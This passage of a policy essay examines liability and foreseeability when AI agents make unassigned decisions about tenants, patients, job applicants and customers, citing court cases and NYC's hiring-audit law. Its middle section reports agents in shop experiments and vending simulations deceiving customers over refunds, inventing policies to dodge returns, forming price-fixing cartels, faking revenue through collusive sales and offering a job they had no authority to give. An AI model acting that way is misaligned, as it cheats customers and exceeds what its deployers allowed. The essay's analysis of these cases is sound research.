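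US employment discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that, if his allegations were true, employers had delegated the job of rejecting people to Workday, and its software was taking part in the decision instead of applying their criteria "in a rote way". By contrast, she said, a company that sells a spreadsheet program is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort workers by birthdate and filter out those over forty.

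In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed provisionally as a nationwide group action. In mid-2026 she rejected most of another attempt by Workday to have parts of the case dismissed. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, points out that the courts still have not decided whether a supplier is liable.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes that Mobley's lawyers want. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination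 law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all, a view that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive.

Chang thinks that ordinary agency law supports Mobley. A supplier is an employer's agent if the employer agrees to the relationship, the supplier acts on the employer's behalf and under its control, and the supplier either agrees or simply does the work. Control is the hardest element to establish, because employers can't inspect the software's rules. Chang argues that employers still have the right to control the software because they can change its settings, overrule it or cancel the contract. On this view, a supplier would be an agent if recruiters nearly always follow its software's recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. California adopted a similar approach in October 2025. Its employment rules now define agents as including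 anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even through an automated system.

The landlord's email assistant fits neither of Judge Lin's examples. It is more than a spreadsheet, because it chose the criteria and applied them without anyone's review. Under Chang's test, it had all the influence over the decision. But the landlord did not knowingly delegate tenant selection to the provider, and a provider whose terms forbid that use did not knowingly accept it. An applicant could argue that the provider accepted the job by doing it, since its servers produced the ranking. That argument is plausible for a service the provider runs, but Chang would not extend liability to the publisher of an open model that someone else downloads and operates. Under Colorado's rule on sharing fault, the landlord would not share fault with the provider, because the rule covers only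 providers that intended or marketed the use.

The facts of *SafeRent* and *Mobley* differ considerably from a case where a system makes a decision nobody assigned to it. SafeRent sold its scores for choosing tenants, and Workday's customers switched on features for sorting job applicants. *Moffatt* is closer, because Air Canada deployed its chatbot to answer questions and presumably did not expect it to misstate the refund policy. But the chatbot only gave information, and people then made the decision. None of the three cases settles who is liable when an agent doing office work starts choosing among people.

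### Patients: negligence and a rule about clinical tools

A patient whose appointment the clinic moved back five weeks could sue for negligence. She would have to show that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, and that this injured her. The duty is easy to show, and at least in the UK, the clinic cannot avoid it by calling scheduling an administrative task. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about thirty minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument and held that the hospital's duty covered what its reception staff told patients. A clinic that lets software postpone sick people's appointments without any check on their condition has arguably done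 something worse.

Causation is much harder to prove. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer patient's treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. Many US states allow compensation for a lost chance like this one, but England does not. If a five-week delay caused only worry and pain that a doctor could have relieved sooner, the patient might have a small claim. If it didn't make her condition any worse, she would normally have none.

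Discrimination law could help some of the others. US disability law requires clinics to make reasonable changes to their usual practices for disabled patients, whether or not anyone meant to disadvantage them. A patient who missed two visits because of her disability could ask the clinic to stop counting them against her, but only if she knew it was doing so.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care that receives federal money. In 2024, the US health department adopted a regulation written with software in mind, 45 CFR 92.210, which extends the ban to discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, clinics and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

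This rule covers a tool if the organisation uses it to support clinical decisions. When the department adopted the rule, it gave patient scheduling as an example of a use the rule does not cover. The clinic's agent would therefore fall outside the rule, although the general ban in section 1557 would still apply. If the agent had ranked patients by their symptoms, the rule would probably have covered it. So a rule against discriminatory results also depends partly on what people think a tool is for. Even if the rule covered the agent, the duty to look for risky inputs might not apply, because an attendance record does not directly measure any of the listed characteristics.

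The rule appears to remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulations only to the extent that they treated gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. But the health department is subject to the same executive order on disparate impact as HUD, so it is unlikely to enforce the rule vigorously against unintended discrimination. Private claims are also uncertain, because under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, and some courts apply the same limit to race claims under section 1557.

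### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

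The new directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

The shop's customer therefore can't use the directive to recover her refund. If the fridge had leaked and ruined her floor, she could claim for the floor from the fridge's manufacturer, but that claim would not involve the agent. The applicant who lost a viewing has suffered no injury or property damage, and distress counts only if it amounts to a medically recognised condition. She would have to rely on discrimination law. EU rules against racial discrimination cover housing available to the public, include unintentional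 discrimination, and shift the burden of proof to the landlord once she has established facts that suggest discrimination.

The clinic's patient has a better chance. If the delay injured her, she could claim against the agent's provider by showing that the software was not as safe as people were entitled to expect. A court considers reasonably foreseeable uses of the product, so the provider can't rely only on the use it intended. The court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the provider refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

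In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have given similar help to people suing over careless use of AI, including for discrimination. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so claims over a lost flat still depend on national courts and their ordinary rules of evidence.

### Finding out, proving it and getting help in time

Most of the harms are too small to justify a lawsuit. Moffatt recovered a few hundred dollars because British Columbia runs a cheap tribunal that decides claims on paper. Few of the shop's nineteen customers would go to the trouble of filing a claim, and a shop that knows this can make money from wrongful refusals. Suppose it owed ten of them £300 each. If only one claims, the shop pays £300 and keeps £2,700. To remove the profit, a court or regulator would have to make it pay ten times the value of that claim.

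Class actions are one way to do this, because they combine many small claims into one large enough to pay for lawyers and experts. The *SafeRent* settlement shows they can work when a single product treats everybody in the same way. Judge Lin similarly treated Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants as a single policy, though she could change that view in March. A class action would be harder against a general agent that judges applicants by salary in one inbox and by the tone of their notes in the next. Public authorities are better placed in such cases. A consumer regulator can fine the shop without finding all nineteen customers, as long as it has the staff and political backing to investigate.

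Many people will never find out that they have a claim. The fifty-two applicants heard nothing, and even in *Mobley*, Workday argues that there is no evidence its software scored most of the people who joined. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that a court had to order Workday to hand over its customer list. Notices would help, but only if businesses know what to disclose and then disclose it.

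Fair housing groups have another method that does not depend on disclosure. They send pairs of testers who differ in only one characteristic and compare how landlords treat them. The method suits email agents well. A group could write to two hundred landlords as a nurse with a voucher and as a nurse without one, and count the invitations, without knowing which landlords used an agent. The replies would reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see. This testing becomes harder when the groups lose their funding.

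Proving causation is difficult even for people who know that software was involved. Workday says applicants in the case report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the features may not explain the rejections. The comparison is limited evidence, however, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing, whatever the employer uses. Determining whether the features changed which applicants succeeded requires data on applicants' ages, which Workday says the evidence in the case does not contain.

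A duty to keep records would make such disputes easier to settle. The log in which the landlord's agent notes what it did with each message, and why, would be strong evidence for an applicant and sometimes for the landlord. Courts and tribunals could also draw conclusions from missing records. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was in the best position to show what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no evidence, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. Similarly, if a deployer kept no record, a court could presume that its agent's unexplained ranking caused the rejection. This presumption would be harsh on a landlord who did not know his agent was ranking applicants, so a legislature might reasonably apply it to larger businesses first.

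Legal remedies also come late. Moffatt waited fifteen months for a small-claims decision, the SafeRent plaintiffs waited two and a half years for a settlement, and Mobley's lawyers will argue about who may join his case four years after he sued. People refused a flat still need a home in the meantime. A court can sometimes order the landlord to keep the flat empty while the case continues, but only if the applicant complains within days. Compensation helps a patient whose cancer has spread much less than an earlier appointment would have.

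Liability is usually defended as a way to prevent harm by making businesses careful beforehand, and it probably does this for companies that expect to be sued. A provider with ten thousand customers can test its assistant on invented rental inboxes, fix the problems it finds for every customer at once, and insure against the remaining claims. The landlord lets his flat perhaps once every two years and has probably never heard of disparate impact. The threat of a lawsuit will hardly change how he acts when he doesn't know he is making the decision. Liability would therefore prevent more undesignated decisions if providers bore part of it, but contract terms, the limits of agency law and the directive's short list of harms all make providers harder to hold liable than their customers.

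## Can anyone foresee which decisions an agent will make?

The landlord never thought he was delegating the choice of a tenant, but anyone who compared the sixty enquiries with the eight viewing slots could have foreseen that the agent would have to choose among the enquirers. Supporters of the different triggers disagree about how typical his case is.

Use-based law depends on someone foreseeing an agent's decision. In the EU the provider must name it before the sale, and in Colorado the deployer must expect it early enough to give notice. Supporters of these laws therefore predict that a careful person who knows an agent's task, its tools and the people who write to it could list nearly all the consequential decisions it will make. They think that undesignated decisions mostly result from inattention and that a duty to think ahead would prevent most of them.

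Supporters of capability-based triggers predict that even careful people would leave many decisions off their lists, and that the lists would go out of date whenever the agent got a new tool or model. Kolt finds two familiar problems of delegation in AI agents: the person who delegates has less information than the agent about what it is doing, and has left some choices to its discretion. Gardhouse and colleagues read the AI Act as tacitly assuming that a system has clear limits when someone deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They consider these assumptions brittle for agents that act and adapt on their own.

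The two sides are sometimes arguing about different questions, because foreseeing that an agent will decide about refunds is different from foreseeing that it will refuse them. A use-based trigger requires only foreseeing that the agent will make such decisions. A provider that has to test and fix its product before selling it also needs some idea of what the agent will decide.

### A shop in an office

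Project Vend, in which Claude ran an office shop and gave too many discounts, is a good case to examine for surprises because the job was real and broad. In the first phase, which took place in spring 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets of goods in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email a wholesaler, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices.

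It was easy to predict that an agent with control over prices would make decisions about discounts, but harder to predict what it would decide. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off even though, as one of them pointed out, they made up about 99% of its customers. It agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

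Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a second agent as its chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount would.

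A smaller incident is more relevant to decisions nobody assigned to the agent. An employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list and employment is one of Colorado's seven domains, but hardly anyone completing a form about a snack shop would have selected either category.

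The same system did worse at the *Wall Street Journal*, where, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Customers in both offices were often trying to make the agent misbehave, so these results probably exaggerate how erratic an agent would be with ordinary customers, such as people looking for a flat. But an agent running a snack shop has few chances to do anything serious, so we can't infer from these results how many important decisions a busier agent would face. Anthropic itself concluded that forecasting how agents will behave in the real world is very hard.

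Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, has since given agents wider responsibilities. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the agents made all the business decisions. The company later opened a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, human employees and an AI manager called Luna. Its founders discussed the shop in an interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast.

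In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Dismissals are highly foreseeable once an agent manages staff, so this decision was hardly unassigned. The effect of forgetting the policy is harder to foresee, because Luna might treat two equally late workers differently if somebody reminded it of the rules in only one case.

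### Refunds in a simulated year

Simulations are less realistic, but they let researchers give many models the same job. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first of Andon Labs' vending simulations, tested whether a model could run a business coherently for a long time. Some early failures were breakdowns, including one that no list of expected decisions would have contained. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly treated its stock as delivered, searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed.

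Models soon became good enough for their business decisions to be worth studying. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version, in which each model runs the business for a simulated year, five times, while dealing with dishonest suppliers, other disruptions, and customers' requests for refunds.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench with an average balance of $8,017.59. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model was told to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar but never sent it. The business magazine Inc. reports that the model had considered the risk of bad reviews but decided that a refund would take too much time. When it reviewed its year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful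 strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

Later models handled refunds very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received for faulty goods, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also received hundreds and paid them all. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lying about refunds in the next Claude model, although it still fixed prices with competitors. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that by August, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record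 to $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

Software companies routinely replace the models in their products. After such a change, the shop's agent could go from paying every valid claim to paying none, even if its instruction, tools and returns policy stayed the same. It was obvious that the agent would make decisions about refunds, but nobody could know how the new model would decide without testing it.

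These results call for caution because the instruction to do "whatever it takes" encourages worse conduct than "hold down costs", and because several of the models recognised that they were in a simulation. A study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, partly addresses the first problem. They told 20 commercial models to maximise profits for a simulated year and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that agents passed off defects as normal product variation, made up company policies to avoid processing returns, and agreed prices with their rivals. Soltes says the agents did these things deliberately to raise profits. That makes their actions fairly predictable, since an unscrupulous shopkeeper would also think of them.

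One result was much less predictable. When Soltes and Jung charged the agents for the computing they used, the agents went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. A shop that capped its monthly software bill might cause the same change without knowing it. The manager would think of the cap as a budgeting decision, and it would probably not appear in any assessment of how the shop treats its customers.

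AI agents can behave dishonestly even without instructions to seek profit. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers that knew more than their buyers did so by default, as well as when told to pursue their own gain. Deployers can test their own agent, but its decisions can also depend on the other agents it meets, which they can't choose. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put AI agents in charge of two coffee roasters with revenue targets. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, they sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at about 60 times the market price so that each could record $30,000 in revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second firm, it turned the proposal down.

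Warnings may not have the effect a deployer expects either. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested twelve models and found that specifying the penalty for breaking a rule can make a model more likely to break it, because the model starts to treat the penalty as a price. If the shop told its agent how large the fine was for refusing a valid claim, the agent might refuse more of them. The researchers also found that different theories of compliance predicted the behaviour of different classes of model.

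Some agents handle refunds well. *MiniCorp* (2026) gave a simulated company a backlog of 32 old damage claims, half of them about orders that had arrived intact. Its agent refunded the genuine claims and paid nothing on the others. The backlog resembles the shop's queue, except that every claim had a right answer. The shop's returns policy left refunds for faulty goods to somebody's discretion, and an agent's choices are hardest to predict in such cases.

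### What people use agents for

AI companies' own records are the best evidence of how often real agents get the chance to make decisions about people, which simulations cannot show. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About half of the actions were in software engineering. Back-office automation came second with roughly 9%, and health care, finance and customer service each made up a few percent or less. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

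McCain and colleagues also studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention, but they watched for trouble instead of checking every step. That works better for a programmer looking at a screen than for a landlord who checks his calendar in the evening.

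In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene. Ten steps leave less room for surprises than a thousand, but the shop's agent needs only about five to refuse a refund: it opens the ticket, finds the order, reads the policy, sends the email and closes the ticket. Many agents also work for private users. Yang and colleagues reported in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) that personal tasks made up 55% of requests to the agent in Perplexity's web browser, and people using an agent at home are unlikely to write down in advance which decisions it might make.

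These figures partly support the case for use-based law. If most agents write code under some supervision, most of their work involves no decision about what anyone can have access to. But the categories are poorly suited to finding undesignated decisions. The landlord's assistant would probably count as office work. Its eight invitations would appear as harmless emails, and the fifty-two people it ignored would not appear at all. A refused refund would seem reversible, since the shop could still pay later. The data are also from 2025 and early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since then.

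### Whom a model favours

A deployer that knows its agent will choose among people must still predict whom it will favour. Researchers study this by giving a model the same case many times and changing only details that should not matter.

The largest such audit of medical decisions is probably *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), by Omar and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions, one with no description of the patient's background and 31 with different descriptions. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBT patients about six or seven times as often as the clinical facts justified.

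The way a patient writes can also affect a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues kept the medical content of patients' messages the same but added typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language. The models became 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. A clinic's agent that reads messages for symptoms could make the same mistake. The finding also makes the landlord's preference for tidy covering notes seem more plausible.

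In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), an older audit, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for advice on where to live in large American cities and varied the race of the person asking. The model recommended different neighbourhoods depending on race, much as estate agents do when they illegally steer buyers. This is only indirect evidence about tenant selection, because steering affects where people look for a home, whereas the landlord's agent decided who could see one.

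All of these experiments tested assigned decisions. The researchers gave the model a short prompt asking for a recommendation about one person, so it was clear that a decision was wanted. The landlord's agent had sixty untidy emails and a calendar, and nobody had asked it about anyone. The audits can therefore show which irrelevant details sway a model's judgement and should worry a deployer. They can't show how often an agent ranks people without being asked, or whether it is more or less biased when it does. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the agent notices the stakes at all.

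There is some evidence that results from a clean test do not carry over to a messier setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied models that screened job applicants. Simple instructions against bias worked well in simple prompts. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This direction may surprise people who expect software to repeat historical discrimination. An agent that reads sixty emails and a calendar has much more context than these models had, so its decisions might well shift more.

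### Predictable in kind

The table sorts the invented cases and some of the real and simulated ones by whether someone could have named the decision beforehand.

| The agent's job | What it decided | Could a careful person have listed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a shop's support queue | To refuse refunds | Yes, since customers ask for money and the agent can pay it |
| Arrange viewings of a flat | Which eight of sixty applicants to invite | Yes, once there were more applicants than slots |
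| Cut missed appointments | To postpone patients with poor attendance | Probably, though most people would think first of reminders |
| Manage a shop and its staff | To dismiss a worker | Yes |
| Sell snacks in an office | To offer someone a security job | Hardly |
| Run a vending business | To stop reviewing refund requests because thinking cost money | Refunds, yes; the reason for ignoring them, hardly |

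Most of these decisions were predictable in kind, which supports use-based law more than its critics suggest. In the first three cases, people wanted something that the agent could give, withhold or delay. A deployer could find many undesignated decisions by asking what its agent can do for people and who will ask it to. But the first question is about capability. Someone who knew that the clinic's agent could change the appointment book and read attendance records would be much more likely to foresee that it might postpone patients than someone who knew only that the clinic had bought scheduling software.

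The security job supports the other side. Claudius made the offer using only its existing ability to send messages, so nobody could have predicted it from a list of its permissions. Better foresight would not have helped much. A general limit on its authority, such as an instruction never to employ anyone or a rule that no offer counts until a human signs it, would have dealt with the offer without anyone having to predict it.

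Decisions also seem more foreseeable once they have happened. After *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, it seems obvious that a chatbot might misstate a fare rule, but the airline deployed one anyway. Simulations make the problem worse because their designers choose the situations an agent will face, such as refund requests. An agent can surprise people only where something unplanned can happen, and few researchers have watched agents closely in such settings, so the known cases are biased towards predictable ones.

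Providers and deployers may also fail to foresee decisions that a careful person could. The provider has not seen the clinic's appointment book, and the clinic may never have used an agent before. The AI Act requires planning for reasonably foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems, so it does not require this of the makers of many general assistants.

### Asking deployers to predict

A study of agent logs could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit 200 deployers, including shops, letting agencies and clinics, just before they started using an agent. Each deployer would list the decisions about people it expected the agent to make. A separate panel of experts would do the same after seeing the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. After three months, reviewers who had not seen either list would read a random sample of the logs and mark every consequential decision, including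 delays and unanswered messages.

Suppose the reviewers found 500 decisions, of which the deployers had predicted 200 and the experts 450. Then most of the decisions were foreseeable but the deployers had missed many of them, which would support a duty to make a proper assessment before use. If the experts had also predicted only 200, the supporters of capability-based triggers would have a much stronger case, because better assessments would still miss most of the decisions. The researchers would also have to count predictions that did not come true. Otherwise, an expert could score perfectly by listing every decision an agent might conceivably make, even though a clinic could not use such a list.

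The sample would have to be large if agents rarely make decisions nobody assigned to them. If one task in a thousand contains such a decision, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would also need logs that cover every incoming message, and a lawful basis for reading those logs.

A cheaper experiment could test whether existing audits are a good guide. Researchers could give one copy of an agent sixty invented emails and ask it to rank the applicants, then give another copy the same emails and ask it only to arrange viewings. They could swap the applicants' names, benefits and writing styles between runs to see whether the same kinds of applicants lose out in both tasks. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, since the vending results changed so much between model versions.

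AI companies could do some of this work sooner than anyone else. They already use models to classify large numbers of agents' actions, and they could search for cases in which an agent ranked, refused or ignored people during a task with an ordinary description. They would still need to collect the deployers' predictions before the agent starts work.

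## Do companies identify and disclose their automated decisions?

Under a use-based law, a company that foresees what its agent will decide must still conclude that the law covers the decision and then disclose it in a notice, an audit or a register. A company may fail to do this because it doesn't know that its software is deciding anything, or because it knows and prefers not to disclose it, and outsiders can't tell which.

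The best test so far is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

### A trigger that employers apply to themselves

Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses a covered tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer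 can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the department's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

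Whether the law covers an employer depends on how its recruiters use the software, so nobody can tell by inspecting the software. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical tools and only one of them be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. It doesn't have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

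### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The researchers call the situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent employer is violating the law or was never covered by it. They therefore reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. They list seven possible explanations for finding nothing, which have very different legal consequences.

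| Why the students might have found nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes |
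| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, which would leave them with nothing to disclose. The sample is also limited because it came mostly from employers that had hired graduates of one university. The students never applied for a job, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

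Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Either the law covers very few employers or many have misclassified themselves, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

Some employers appear to have known they were covered and kept quiet. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below that. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

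Employers may well also save money by not disclosing. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, so an employer that thinks it has a 2% chance of paying the maximum fine has an expected cost of $10,950. Publishing an audit with bad results could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report. The gap could reflect undisclosed automated decisions, but some of the software may not rank or reject anyone. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and employers sometimes replaced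 an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

### What the city checked

According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. That figure is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Candidates who don't know that software rejected them also have no reason to complain.

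The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also covers the department's own checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that offers help with such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers had already listed all 32 as having published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department read those audits leniently. It doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, which matter most for judging self-classification.

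The department was poorly equipped to do better. Its commissioner at the time told the city council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. The department told the Comptroller, accurately, that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It refused the other two, which were to research why complaints were so rare and to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it had that power and rarely used it.

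The city's department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, according to *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The briefing lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of audits and notices since these changes, so it is not yet clear whether employers have responded.

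Most employers in these studies that use a covered tool bought it for hiring, so they knew they had it. Their main question was whether the law covered the way they used it. With an undesignated decision, the user is more likely not to realize that he has such a tool. Suppose the landlord owned a building in New York and told his email assistant to "set up interviews with promising people" for a caretaker's job. The assistant picks five of forty applicants, and he sees only the five interviews. The law would probably cover him more clearly than a large company whose recruiters also read the applications, because he relied on the assistant's choice alone. But he doesn't think of his email assistant as a hiring tool, so he would never look up the law, and if an inspector asked whether he used one, he would honestly answer no.

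### Registers of algorithms

Government agencies' disclosures may also be incomplete, even though agencies have no trade secrets to protect and usually no competitors. A separate law, Local Law 35, requires New York City agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. At a council hearing in October 2024, a council member asked why tools that state auditors had found at the education department were missing from these reports. An official replied that agencies are responsible for identifying their own tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024).

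The latest annual report lists a record number of tools. But the Comptroller's follow-up audit found that the city still has no complete inventory, as City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported in August. UK central government departments have had to publish records of such tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The register has grown since. Some officials may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but these gaps also suggest that self-reporting can fail through confusion and low priority, even when those reporting have relatively little to hide.

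The EU has a better design, which requires providers to list systems they claim are exempt under Article 6(3) in an EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council kept it in the Digital Omnibus. The database shows authorities which provider is claiming each exemption, so they can check the doubtful cases. New York has no such list, so employers could wait until someone asked before claiming that the law didn't apply to them.

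The database will reveal little about undesignated decisions, however, because it covers only systems whose intended purpose is on the high-risk list. A provider that thinks its email assistant has no listed purpose claims no exemption and registers nothing. The assistant's absence from the database therefore doesn't show whether the provider is right, or whether it considered the question at all.

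### What agent developers publish

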